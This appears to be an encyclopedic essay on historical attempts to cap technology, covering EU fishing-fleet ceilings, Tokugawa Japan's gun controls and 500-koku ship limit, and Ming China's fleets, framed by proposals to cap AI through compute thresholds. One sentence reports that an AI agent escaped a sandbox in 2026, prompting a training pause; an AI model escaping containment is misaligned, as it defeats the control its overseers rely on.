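# Historical attempts to freeze a technology at a fixed capability level

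## What it means to cap a technology

A cap, or ceiling, is a rule that permits a technology up to a stated level but not beyond it. The European Union, for example, caps its fishing fleets. Each member country has one ceiling on the combined engine power of its boats, in kilowatts, and another on their combined gross tonnage, a measure of volume. Under what the European Commission calls an "entry-exit" system, a new boat may join a national fleet only after the same amount of power and tonnage has left it.

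Governments and communities have tried, or are said to have tried, to hold many other technologies at a set level. The best-known cases include the treatment of ocean-going ships in Ming China and of firearms and ship size in Tokugawa Japan, and the technology rules of Amish churches in North America. In the twentieth century, governments signed treaties on warships, nuclear tests and missiles, and limited exports of computers and encryption. Historians dispute several of these accounts, and some of the cases may not be caps at all.

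Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in these cases. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that lab employees had asked the US government for help with a plan to slow AI down. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems become, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Such plans depend on a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which development must stop or stronger safeguards must be in place. One threshold that some developers already use, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and deploy biological or chemical weapons. A threshold that requires development to stop is a cap, while one that requires safeguards acts as a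 cap only until somebody shows that the safeguards exist.

### Bans, delays, retrenchment and lack of demand

A ban forbids a technology, or a use of it, altogether, as the Mine Ban Treaty does for anti-personnel landmines. Gessert and Cover (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the US arms control agency, treated a ban as a limit of zero. That is arithmetically correct, but bans and caps work quite differently in practice. An inspector who finds a banned technology has usually found a violation, whereas a capped technology is legal up to the limit, so the inspector has to measure it. A cap also leaves a working industry, with trained engineers, operating just below the limit.

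A delay stops work for a time without fixing a capability level. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Constantin reports the company's complaint that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is one reason delays by a single party tend to be short.

Retrenchment means giving up a capability already held, usually by stopping its funding. South Africa went further. It ended its nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and became the first country to eliminate all its nuclear capabilities unilaterally, according to *How to control?*, a teaching text on forms of arms control from EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning.

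Growth can also stop without any rule because people no longer want more. *Arms Races*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), collects examples among military rivalries. In Huntington's account, France and Germany kept enlarging their armies against each other from the mid-1870s to the mid-1890s. Tensions then eased and the build-up slowed on both sides, although no treaty set troop numbers.

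All of these can look alike, since in each a technology stops growing, and they can also overlap. A study commissioned by the campaign group Seas At Risk found unused capacity under the EU's national fleet ceilings. A country whose fleet is well below its ceiling is obeying a cap, but the cap is probably not what keeps the fleet small. Money, fuel prices or a shortage of fish may be limiting it instead.

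### Limits on number and limits on power

A quantitative limit restricts the number of units, or the total amount, a party may have. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, in force from 1992, allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact each 20,000 tanks, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Old and new tanks counted equally toward the limit.

A qualitative limit restricts how powerful a single unit may be, for example by limiting a ship's tonnage, a test's explosive yield or a missile's range. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This qualitative rule banned a category of missile defined by its range, but it set no ceiling on range, because missiles that flew further than 5,500 kilometres fell outside it. Dudzinsky and Digby (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional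 Armaments*, a RAND report with the same title as Gessert and Cover's, regarded a ban on a category as the most restrictive form of qualitative constraint, if it covered development and testing as well as production and deployment.

Quantitative and qualitative limits are hard to separate in practice. Gessert and Cover doubted that anyone could define a purely qualitative constraint, since a rule against an improved weapon must specify how many are allowed, even if the number is zero. Similarly, a limit on the number of tanks requires someone to decide which characteristics make a vehicle a tank. The EU fleet ceiling is a quantitative limit, but it applies to the total power and tonnage of a country's boats, so a country can replace two small trawlers with one large one of the same combined power and tonnage.

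Counting weapons can miss important changes in their capability. Huntington recounts that in 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line, the largest class of warship, against 45 for France. The French concentrated on building steam ships and converting existing ships to steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. Britain's lead in sailing ships had grown from less than two to one to 35 against 10. Someone counting only sailing ships would have concluded that France was falling further behind, when it had drawn level in the steam ships that mattered.

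### Why rules limit a proxy, and what follows

People who cap a technology usually want to limit its capability, such as how many fish a fleet can take or how much damage a weapon can do. Few rules limit capability directly, because it is hard to measure and often depends on the other side. Gessert and Cover graded weapon improvements by whether they threatened to give one side a decisive advantage, forced rivals into a major response, or only made the weapon more efficient. The grade depended on the existing military balance, so the same gun could receive different grades in different decades.

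Rule-makers therefore limit a proxy, something they can measure in place of the capability itself. Engine power, for example, is a proxy for fishing power. For AI, the proxy usually proposed is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of such limits, calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk". It argues that officials can measure compute and act on it before a dangerous model exists, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once it exists.

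The cost of using a proxy shows up in a very simple model:

capability = resources used × efficiency

Resources are the inputs that an inspector can count. Efficiency is the output people get from each unit of input. Suppose a fleet is capped at 1,000 kilowatts of engine power and can catch 1 tonne of fish a year per kilowatt, or 1,000 tonnes in total. The owners then fit better sonar and nets, which double the catch per kilowatt to 2 tonnes. The fleet still complies with the cap, but it can now catch 2,000 tonnes a year.

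| Efficiency (tonnes per kilowatt) | Capability under a fixed cap of 1,000 kW | Cap needed to hold capability at 1,000 tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 kW |
| 2 | 2,000 tonnes | 500 kW |
| 4 | 4,000 tonnes | 250 kW |

If only resources are capped, capability grows as fast as efficiency does. To freeze capability, a regulator has to keep lowering the cap so that it equals the target capability divided by current efficiency. This is politically awkward because it means taking boats away from people who have followed the rules.

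Fisheries scientists call this growth in efficiency technological creep. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* first calculates nominal effort, which is engine power multiplied by days at sea and by the share of the fleet that is active. A fleet of 1,000 kilowatts that fishes for 200 days with 72 percent of its capacity active puts in 144,000 kilowatt-days. The paper then adjusts for creep to get effective effort. It estimates that creep averages 3.5 percent a year, a rate at which fishing power doubles in about 20 years. The rate ranges from 1.4 percent for industrial fleets to 5 percent for small-scale ones, so a regulator who lowered every ceiling by the average would restrict industrial boats too much and small-scale boats too little.

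Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly, of the University of British Columbia, drew on more than 50 studies and estimated a lower figure, about 2 percent a year. Palomares told SeafoodSource that a fleet of 10 boats today will have the fishing power of 20 a generation from now and 40 a generation after that. The catch does not necessarily reveal the change either, because landings can hold steady while the boats improve and the stock shrinks. According to the UBC Institute for the Oceans and Fisheries, Pauly said the new equipment helps crews make up for the shrinking supply of fish.

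Creep of 2 or 3 percent a year leaves a regulator time to react, but creep in AI is much faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. To hold capability still, a cap on training compute would have to shrink each year to between a third and a sixtieth of its previous size. The width of that range is also a problem, because a regulator cannot schedule the reductions without knowing how large they should be.

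In the model, resources and efficiency are separate, but they may not be in practice. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that AI researchers need compute to develop and test better algorithms, so a limit on compute may slow efficiency gains too. A limit could also speed up those gains, because engineers who cannot add resources can grow only through efficiency and may work harder at it. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer could easily differ between technologies.

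Besides improving efficiency, people can get around a proxy by substitution, moving effort from what the rule limits to something unrestricted that serves the same purpose. For example, a fishing boat owner who may not add engine power can use more net instead. Marchal, Andersen and colleagues studied several European fleets in *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality* and concluded that features outside the traditional measures, such as gear type, net length and crew size, may have a substantial effect on catch rates. Danish and French trawlers had gradually taken up twin trawls, in which one boat tows two nets side by side. Some owners would no doubt have bought the new gear without a ceiling, so such a switch alone does not prove that a rule caused it.

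A proxy can also be too strict. The fisheries group CFFA notes that safer vessels, decent cabins and low-carbon engines may all need extra space. Under a tonnage ceiling, that space counts as fishing capacity even if it doesn't help the vessel catch more fish.

### Four questions to ask of any cap

The same four questions apply to every attempt to hold a technology at a level.

1. What did the rule limit, and how did anyone measure it? The answer identifies the proxy, and with it the likely routes for efficiency and substitution.

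2. Who wanted the limit, and why? The stated reason is not always the working one. When a state restrains itself, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning text observes, outsiders often cannot tell a real concern about arms from a shortage of money or technical skill. A state may even hold back in order to keep a rival from arming while it builds up its own abilities.

3. Who could break the limit, and at what cost? This takes in verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps to the limit, and whatever punishment follows a breach. Some agreements have had neither. Gessert and Cover give the example of the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war: the parties had to rely on their own intelligence services and on whatever action each chose to take alone. Open departure counts as well. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland withdrew from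 the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025, as Russia's war in Ukraine made a large conflict on NATO's eastern flank look more likely.

4. Did the technology itself stop improving? It may have stood still in the one respect that the rule covered and advanced in others, or stood still in one country and advanced next door.

The fourth question needs separate evidence, because the existence of a rule, obedience to it and technical stagnation are three different findings. Scholars of environmental treaties draw a similar line. The IPCC's *Working Group III* report on climate mitigation distinguishes implementation (governments turning an accord into domestic law and policy) from compliance (whether countries adhere to it) and effectiveness (whether it changes behaviour in a way that advances its goals). Stagnation is not quite the same as effectiveness either, since a fisheries minister who wants to protect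 cod may accept better sonar if the cod survive.

The EU fishing fleet has legal ceilings and its counted capacity has fallen, but this doesn't show that its technology has been frozen. Agence Europe's *Several segments of EU fishing fleet continue to suffer* describes a Commission study, published in April 2026, that found a steady decline in tonnage and engine power across the 22 coastal member states since 2000. The same study found that parts of the fleet were still out of balance with the fish available to them, and nothing in the research on creep suggests that fishing technology has stood still.

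A historian can wrongly credit a decree with freezing a technology because the technology barely changed afterwards. The text of a decree shows only that somebody issued it. Evidence that people obeyed it has to come from sources such as inspection records, fines and court cases, and evidence that the technology stagnated has to come from surviving ships, guns or machines. Showing that the decree caused the stagnation also requires some sign that someone able and willing to go further held back because of it, such as a cancelled design or a refused licence. For older cases, that evidence can be thin, partly because restraint may leave fewer records than construction does.

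## Firearms and ship size in Tokugawa Japan

Tokugawa Japan is the most famous supposed example of a country giving up a weapon. The Tokugawa shoguns were military rulers who governed from Edo (now Tokyo) between 1603 and 1868, while regional lords called daimyo ran their own domains under them. Historians of Japan have rejected most of the popular story that the country had more and better guns than Europe around 1600 and then went back to the sword. The shogunate did set a numerical limit on the size of ships, which is less famous but closer to a cap than anything it did about guns.

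### How guns arrived and spread

The traditional story begins in 1543, when a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to Tanegashima, an island south of Kyushu. According to the Japanese transport ministry's history page, *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, the island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and ordered a sword maker to copy them. A matchlock's trigger lowers a slow-burning cord into a pan of priming powder, which sets off the main charge.

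The historian Thomas Conlan (2003) considers the chronicle behind this story unreliable. Its author wrote 63 years after the event and glorified the island's ruling family. Simpler firearms had also reached the region earlier. Archaeologists have found bullets at an Okinawan fort that fell in 1458. In 1466, an official from the Ryukyu kingdom, which ruled Okinawa, startled bystanders in Kyoto by setting off a gun.

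Matchlocks spread fast in Japan. By 1545 smiths were copying them at Negoro, Sakai and Kunitomo in central Japan. At first, lords gave each other single guns as diplomatic gifts. In 1550 the warlord Oda Nobuhide ordered 500, the largest order up to then. The Portuguese traveller Fernão Mendes Pinto put the number of guns in Japan at 300,000 only six years later, which is hard to believe if the largest order had so recently been 500.

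Army lists are a better guide to how widely guns were used. In 1592 the Date family of Sendai, in the north, raised 100 gunners, 100 spearmen and 50 archers for the invasion of Korea. In 1600, in the campaign that brought the Tokugawa to power, the family fielded 1,200 gunners in a force of about 2,700. Gun units made up about 30 percent of all Japanese forces by the time of the invasion of Korea.

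Historians now doubt that Oda Nobunaga's gunners fired in rotation to keep up a continuous barrage at the battle of Nagashino in 1575, the example popular histories usually give of the new warfare. Nobunaga probably had fewer guns than the legend claims, and some of his officers had taken command of their units only days before, which left little time for drill. Even so, by 1600 Japanese smiths could make guns in quantity and Japanese generals relied on them.

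### Perrin's case that Japan gave up the gun

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the Japanese case famous with *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). His central claim was that a civilised country "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and successfully returned to a more primitive one. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, a post by the blogger lupusyonderboy, quotes this claim at length.

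The historian Richard Watt reviewed Perrin's book for Dartmouth's alumni magazine in *A Giant Step Back* (1979). According to Watt, Perrin thought that Japan probably surpassed every European nation in the number and quality of its guns and in the skill of its gunners, and lagged only in artillery. If that is right, an inability to keep up does not explain the later decline.

Perrin then described how the shogunate slowly and quietly reduced gunmaking. Tokugawa Ieyasu, the first Tokugawa shogun, brought the trade under central control, and the government ordered fewer and fewer guns while paying the smiths to stay idle. Kirkus Reviews (1979) admired the patience of this approach, which in effect abolished guns without ever officially banning them. Perrin's evidence that it worked included a report by John Rodgers, a US naval officer who visited Tanegashima, the island that gave the Japanese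 gun its name, in 1855. Rodgers wrote that the islanders "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms".

Watt thinks the major motive was probably class resentment. A samurai, a member of the hereditary warrior class, spent years mastering the sword, bow and spear, and a farmer with a few weeks of training could shoot him dead. An essay published by the Nippon Foundation lists three further reasons from the book: a wish to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, a reputation abroad that already made Japan look too strong to invade, and contempt for a Western culture of guns, Christianity and commerce. The essay is sympathetic to Perrin but questions whether ethics and taste alone could determine how a state arms itself. That doubt seems right, and of the three reasons, only Japan's reputation abroad explains how giving up guns could have been safe.

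Perrin, who had fought in the Korean War, wrote with nuclear weapons in mind. The magazine *Rain* reviewed his book alongside the collection *The Dangers of Nuclear War*, under the title *Giving Up the Bomb*. Perrin conceded that Japan offered "no exact analogy" to the nuclear dilemma. He drew the wider lesson that people can guide technological progress, direct it "and even stop" it, although they talk about it as a force outside human control. Watt was doubtful, since the Japanese had done this in a closed feudal society during a long peace. Perrin also concluded that a no-growth economy is compatible with a prosperous and civilised life, but Watt could not see how the story of the gun proved that.

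### What the rulers ordered

Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan shortly before the Tokugawa took over, issued the best-known decree, the 1588 "sword hunt". Its first article required farmers to surrender swords, short swords, bows, spears, firearms and any other weapons. The second article mentioned only swords and short swords (Enomoto 2018, *Giving Up the Gun?*), and Hideyoshi's collectors seem to have followed that one. In Kaga province they took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, and listed no guns. From a district near Osaka in 1590 they took nearly 3,000 blades and 26 guns. Enomoto, drawing on the Japanese historians Hisashi Fujiki and Kouichi Takei, concludes that the measure was mainly about class. Hideyoshi wanted to control who wore swords in public, so that anybody could tell a warrior from a farmer.

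The Tokugawa shogunate began by restricting the supply of guns. In 1607 it made Nagahama, the town next to Kunitomo, the authorised centre for guns and gunpowder. Nagahama's smiths could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting to Edo. Orders fell, and some smiths switched to making swords and tools or left for the port of Sakai. Ieyasu responded by appointing a magistrate to keep the rest in place and by paying them a stipend whether they made guns or not, which gave them less reason to sell guns on the side. Around 1625 Nagahama had four master families of gunsmiths and forty ordinary ones. From 1632 other magistrates applied similar restrictions to powder and ammunition.

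These controls were not fully effective. Sakai went on making guns in large numbers, so Nagahama cannot have been the only legal source for long. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and then opened a hidden gun works at home, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, another page from the transport ministry (MLIT).

The shogunate later began restricting gun ownership, largely because it feared that bandits and masterless samurai would get hold of village guns. After several local confiscations in the 1630s and 1640s, it issued an edict in 1657 for the Kantō, the region around Edo. Villagers there could use guns to scare animals away from crops and to hunt in the mountains, but for little else. In 1661 the shogunate told lords and magistrates in the Kantō to license hunters and confiscate all other guns. It repeated the order in 1675, which suggests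 that many lords and magistrates had ignored it.

Tsunayoshi, the fifth Tokugawa shogun, extended the system to the whole country. From 1685 nobody could use a gun without the local lord's permission, and two years later a new Commissioner of Firearms began searching for unregistered guns in the Kantō. Professional hunters owned their guns and held licences for them. Farmers' guns nominally became the lord's property, and farmers borrowed them for a season or a year, with a wooden plaque as the permit. Villages kept track of the permits and paid for repairs. Enomoto mentions a villager who asked to keep a gun for another year, but the village judged him selfish and the gun went to somebody more trustworthy.

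Tsunayoshi's notorious laws protecting animals also shaped the gun rules. Officials urged farmers to frighten boar and deer with blanks, and to bury dead animals instead of eating them. Penalties for breaking the animal laws went up to death, but lords often made only token efforts to enforce them. Under the Tokugawa system, a lord could usually neglect an order as long as his domain stayed quiet and he appeared to obey.

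Controls loosened in the eighteenth century. In 1722 the government of the eighth shogun, Yoshimune, encouraged farmers to use live ammunition again, and officials invited villages to request as many guns as they needed to protect their crops. Kunitomo's smiths gained permission to take private orders in 1731, and Sakai's in 1746. When hidden guns worried the authorities again in the early nineteenth century, inspectors generally offered to register them without punishing the owners.

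These rules governed who could make, buy, hold or fire a gun. They placed no limit on its capabilities, such as a maximum calibre or range, and outlawed no firing mechanism. The shogunate was capable of writing such limits. In 1645 it fixed the dimensions of long and short swords, and in 1721 it set the number of horsemen, foot soldiers and attendants that a lord could bring to Edo, according to the size of his domain. It apparently saw no need to do the same for guns.

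### How many guns the smiths made

The production figures are incomplete, and some of those cited cannot be right. For Nagahama, a commonly cited count is a total of 53 large and 334 small matchlocks from 1625 to 1673, then 34 large and 250 small from 1706 to 1714. These totals would mean that 44 gunsmith families together made about eight guns a year in the first period, and that output then quadrupled to about 32 a year when the trade was supposedly collapsing.

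*Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by lupusyonderboy, gives nearly the same numbers but describes them as standing government orders for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next, later reduced to 35 and 250. That is an average of roughly 190 guns a year, falling to about 140. The blog is based mainly on Perrin and is not a strong source, but its version makes far more sense and fits better with MLIT's statement that about a third of surviving Japanese matchlocks probably came from Kunitomo.

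Sakai's output was larger and changed more.

| Period | Guns made at Sakai |
| --- | --- |
| 1620s | 290 a year |
| 1653 | 3,883 |
| 1657 | 2,483 |
| 1660s | about 2,500 a year |
| 1688–1704 | about 500 a year, or fewer than 50 |

The two figures in the last row differ by a factor of ten, but both come from the same passage in a book by the historian Udagawa, so one is presumably a copying error. The higher figure, about 500 guns a year, is more likely. Sakai had 67 gunsmiths in 1695, and if they made fewer than 50 guns a year, they averaged less than one each, which was probably too few to keep them in business. Even at 500, output had fallen by 80 percent since the 1660s, and by 1715 only about 20 gunsmiths remained.

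The timing suggests that neither the 1607 controls nor peace alone ended gunmaking. The last battles of the civil wars took place in 1615, and the shogunate put down the last big uprising in 1638, but Sakai's smiths were far busier in the 1650s than in the 1620s. The Kantō rules of 1657 and 1661 may have raised demand at first by giving villagers two recognised reasons to own a gun. The number of legally registered guns peaked in 1666 and 1667.

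The sharpest falls in production came at the end of two periods, 1661–1673 and 1688–1704. In the first, gun registration had become established in the Kantō, and in the second Tsunayoshi had extended it across the country. Registration therefore seems to explain much of the decline. The old centres also lost business to local gunsmiths, who could do the same work without the official approval the centres needed, so figures from Sakai and Kunitomo alone probably exaggerate the fall in national production.

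### How many guns people kept

Since the 1980s many Japanese historians have argued from archival records that Perrin was wrong about ownership. Enomoto's article brings together the work of three of them, Fujiki, Takei and Manabu Tsukamoto, partly because English-language writers kept repeating the older story. Supporters of gun control cited Tokugawa Japan as their most successful precedent. David Kopel, an American advocate of gun rights, also cited it, as proof that disarmament required a dictatorship.

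Domain records show that guns were plentiful. In the major parts of the Kumamoto domain, on Kyushu, villagers owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. Their lord fined villagers who failed to carry a short sword. On Shiiba mountain, also on Kyushu, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and there were 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants held more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200.

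The Matsumoto figure needs qualifying because a breakdown of 1,040 guns inspected in that domain, probably from the same survey, lists 500 as confiscated. Surveys in two larger domains, Owari and Kishū, showed the same pattern.

| Domain | Licensed for hunting | Licensed for scaring animals | Licensed for self-defence | Confiscated | Share confiscated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matsumoto | 87 | 439 | 14 | 500 | 48% |
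| Owari | 1,478 | 1,302 | none listed | 3,080 | 53% |
| Kishū | 3,983 | 3,011 | none listed | 8,013 | 53% |

Besides registering guns, officials in these domains confiscated about half of those they found, but they left villagers with thousands of guns and a legal right to use them. Even after the confiscations, Matsumoto's villagers would have had more than twice as many guns as its warriors. SamuraiWiki repeats an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation across Tokugawa Japan. Rodgers's impression of one small island is weak evidence against these figures.

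*The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell 2009), which builds on Tsukamoto's research, describes how villagers treated guns as farm equipment for most of the period, useful against boar and deer but not against people. That began to change in the 1840s, as fear of outlaws and masterless samurai made villagers think of their guns as weapons again.

Villagers also seem to have reached an informal understanding with their lords. Protesters sometimes brought guns to an uprising, but they fired them as signals. Lords mostly refrained from shooting at protesters, because doing so risked their legitimacy with the villagers. The major exception was the rising of 1637–1638 in Kyushu, when both sides shot to kill. Afterwards the lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate soon replaced him, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back.

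Warriors did not give up guns either. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls, and the total had passed 200 by the end of the Tokugawa period. From 1620 the shogun's new year celebrations included a ceremonial salvo. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro 2012), a history thesis about such rituals, describes a painted screen of a 1642 procession by the shogun's heir, with ten matchlocks in scarlet leather covers. In the 1820s a Dutch resident of Nagasaki watched a hunting party parade so many heavy guns that it looked to him like a military inspection.

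One of Perrin's defenders, lupusyonderboy, argues that historians move too quickly from showing that Perrin misread the causes to denying that Japan abandoned firearms at all. This argument has some merit, because Japanese armies did stop shooting at one another for two centuries. But they stopped fighting with swords at the same time. Without battles, Japan could not have made the "reversion to the sword" that the subtitle of Perrin's book describes, and the claim that it gave up guns is wrong.

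### Why gun design stood still

The historians' criticism does not refute the narrower claim that Japanese guns in 1850 worked in much the same way as Japanese guns in 1600. According to MLIT's history of early modern guns, the matchlock was Japan's dominant firearm for more than three centuries. European armies had long since moved on to the flintlock, which strikes a spark from flint and needs no burning cord, and then to the percussion cap.

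Even this claim is too strong, because smiths kept improving the matchlock's barrel and workmanship, though they didn't change how it fired. Kunitomo's makers gave their guns lighter, narrower barrels and began to use screws in the locks. On a collectors' forum, in the thread *Not Giving Up the Gun* (2018), the owner of a matchlock made in 1864 calls it perfect of its kind and writes that many domains had kept working on long-range versions. A collector's opinion of a prized possession is weak evidence, but it fits with what MLIT reports about Kunitomo.

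Japanese gunsmiths and officials knew about the flintlock, which had reached Japan by 1643. A Dutch captain presented one to Yoshimune in 1721. According to SamuraiWiki, Japanese smiths occasionally made flintlocks, but shooters preferred the matchlock, possibly because it had less recoil. Most of the flintlocks in the country remained diplomatic gifts or objects of study.

Historians disagree about why firearms declined. Alexander Astroth, whom lupusyonderboy quotes, argues that manufacturing and innovation stopped in the seventeenth century because the shogunate deliberately ended them. The stipends for idle smiths and the rule against sharing methods support this, as do the trade restrictions that kept lords from buying foreign guns. The historians Conrad Totman and Peter Lorge point to peace instead. Totman wrote in a review of Perrin that "Guns went out of style because war ended", and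 Lorge thought that peace had made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant, without anyone halting or reversing it.

Astroth argues persuasively that the shogunate wanted to keep guns away from the lords, but this does not mean it wanted guns to stay primitive. The shogunate needed to be stronger than its vassals, and better guns in its own arsenal would have helped. If it had tried to freeze the design, one would expect a decree against new mechanisms or a smith punished for making one, and historians on either side of the argument do not seem to have found an example. Manufacturing also continued in the seventeenth century, as Sakai's output in the 1650s shows.

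The secret gun works in Sendai are a rough test of whether shogunal control was the only obstacle to better guns. If it was, a lord who had already evaded it could have gone straight to flintlocks. Flintlocks still did not spread in Japan, which suggests that few people wanted them badly enough.

Weak demand is easy to believe once one considers how long the guns lasted. The number of new guns that a country needs each year is roughly

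guns in use ÷ years that each gun lasts

With 150,000 guns in use, Japan needed about 1,500 new guns a year if each lasted 100 years, and only 750 if each lasted 200. These lifetimes are guesses, but they are plausible because families handed guns down together with their licences, and lupusyonderboy, following Perrin, reports that Japanese soldiers carried converted guns from the 1600s against Russia in 1904. Gunsmiths mostly sold replacements to farmers, who needed a loud bang to frighten boar, and a matchlock did that well enough.

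Lords and senior warriors could afford more effective guns, but they saw a gun as a mark of rank and an instrument of a refined martial art, so they spent their money on decoration, fine cases and exact workmanship instead. Schools that taught the secrets of the matchlock also had little reason to welcome a different mechanism.

Peace probably did most to remove the need for better guns, and registration then shrank the market for them. Lauro likewise attributes the decline in production and military technology to a lack of warfare, official restrictions and limited contact with the outside world. The shogunate intended the restrictions and welcomed the peace, but the stagnation of gun design seems to have been a by-product.

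### How fast Japan rearmed

The lack of interest ended when foreign warships became a threat. In 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai argued that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons, and in 1842 Sakuma Shōzan, a military thinker, judged Edo's coastal defences to be poor. Indifference and lack of money seem to have hindered such men more than prohibition did. When Tokugawa Nariaki, a lord from a branch of the ruling family, sought funds for rearmament, the shogunate could not provide them.

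In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Edo Bay with a squadron of warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate could not afford to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the domains arm themselves. This reversed two and a half centuries of policy and, as Ieyasu would have expected, endangered the shogunate. In 1868 an alliance led by two western domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the Tokugawa.

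Individual warriors could catch up within a few years. Chinese Martial Studies' *Forgetting about the Gun* (2020) reproduces a photograph from the 1860s of a samurai with a traditional sword across his back and an Enfield musket in his hands. The same musket was the British army's main service weapon until 1867. One photograph doesn't show how common such guns were, but at least this man had gone directly from the technology of 1600 to that of a leading European army.

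Buying new guns was quicker than developing them, and Japan's old skills and stocks were also useful. After 1868, the new imperial government took thousands of old matchlocks out of storage, fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and used them against rebellious samurai, according to lupusyonderboy. By 1872, it required civilians to hold a licence for any military-style firearm but exempted hunting guns. The long pause in gun design left Japan vulnerable for a time but did not destroy its ability to make or use guns.

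### The 500-koku limit on ships

The shogunate's rule on ships was a cap in the full sense. It used the koku, a measure of rice equal to about 180 litres, and allowed ships that could carry up to 500 koku. That is roughly 90 cubic metres, or 75 tonnes of rice.

In the usual account, the shogunate seized ships above this size from the lords of western Japan in 1609 and wrote the limit into the Buke Shohatto, its code of conduct for lords, in 1635. It exempted merchant ships in 1638 and repealed the limit in 1853, the year of Perry's arrival. Some histories date the first restriction on ocean-going ships to 1605, and the 1609 seizure applied only to particular lords, so 1635 is the safer starting date for a nationwide cap.

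The shogunate feared that a lord with big ships could move an army by sea and bypass the roads and checkpoints that protected Edo. Several of the western lords had fought against Ieyasu or been slow to support him, and some of them had grown rich on trade with the Asian mainland. Cargo capacity was a crude proxy for this threat, because a ship that could carry 500 koku of soldiers and cannon could carry as much rice. Edo was growing into a huge city and depended on food from other regions, so a strict limit on every ship would have threatened its food supply. The shogunate solved that problem by exempting merchants, which made the limit depend on a ship's use as well as its size.

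Merchant ships soon exceeded the old limit. Yurihama's *橋津丹波屋の千石船の船型と構造*, a local history from a town on the Sea of Japan, describes a ship that belonged to the Tanbaya, a merchant house in the port of Hashizu. An equipment list from 1781 gives its capacity as 800 koku, 60 percent above the limit. The history's title calls it a "thousand-koku ship", the popular name for large coastal trading ships.

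The design of these ships improved as well. In the early Tokugawa period, the *futanari* was one of the main large cargo ships and sailed everywhere from Kyushu to the north-east. Its bow was box-shaped above and sharp below to cut through the water. Builders of a rival type, the *bezaisen*, improved its sailing performance and made it cheaper to run, and it eventually replaced older types in most coastal trade. By the nineteenth century, one of those older types was used for little more than carrying timber along a stretch of the Pacific coast. Shipbuilders therefore kept innovating for two centuries under a regime that is said to have frozen ship design.

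Japanese shipbuilders did not build ships for the open ocean, more likely because of a 1635 decree than because of the 500-koku limit that writers often blame. According to SamuraiWiki, the shogunate that year forbade Japanese people to travel overseas or return from abroad, which ended the system of licensed trading voyages. After that, shipbuilders had no lawful customers for ocean-going ships of any size. The 500-koku limit restricted only capacity, though popular accounts sometimes add that the shogunate outlawed keels and extra masts to keep ships near the coast.

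The cap probably held back large warships, since the lords were the people it still covered after 1638. How much is harder to say, because the lords had other reasons not to build them. Large warships were expensive to build and man, the lords were already paying for households in Edo and regular journeys there, and for two centuries they had no naval enemy to fight. When Perry's squadron arrived, the shogunate needed the lords' warships more than it feared them, and it dropped the limit within months. By 1854 its shipwrights at Uraga, at the mouth of Edo Bay, had finished the *Hōō Maru*, a three-masted Western-style warship.

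## Ming China's withdrawal from the sea

Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644) sent seven large fleets into the Indian Ocean under the eunuch admiral Zheng He. Some of the ships reached East Africa. In the popular account, China abandoned seafaring after the voyages ended, made building large ships a capital crime and forgot how to build them.

This version combines three policies with different dates and purposes. The Ming court stopped paying for the voyages in the 1430s to cut spending. It banned its subjects from private overseas trade from the 1370s until 1567, so the ban was already in force when Zheng He's fleets sailed. The court also issued a few rules about the ships that private people could build, and only these rules are at all like the Tokugawa limit of 500 koku.

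### How big the fleets were

The Yongle emperor took the throne from his nephew by force in 1402 and soon began ordering ships. Ian Miller (2020), in *Fir and Empire*, a history of China's forests, gives totals from the Veritable Records, the court's official chronicle. The emperor ordered 561 ships in 1403, 1,180 in a single edict of 1405, and 2,868 in all by his death in 1424. Zheng He took about 250 ships on each voyage. Many of the ships ordered had other purposes, such as the invasion of Annam, in what is now northern Vietnam.

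The emperor had ordered 2,339 ships by the end of 1407, or about 470 a year, but he ordered only 529 more over the next 17 years, or about 31 a year. Some shipyards may not have filled their orders, but the figures suggest that the building boom had ended more than a decade before the voyages were suspended.

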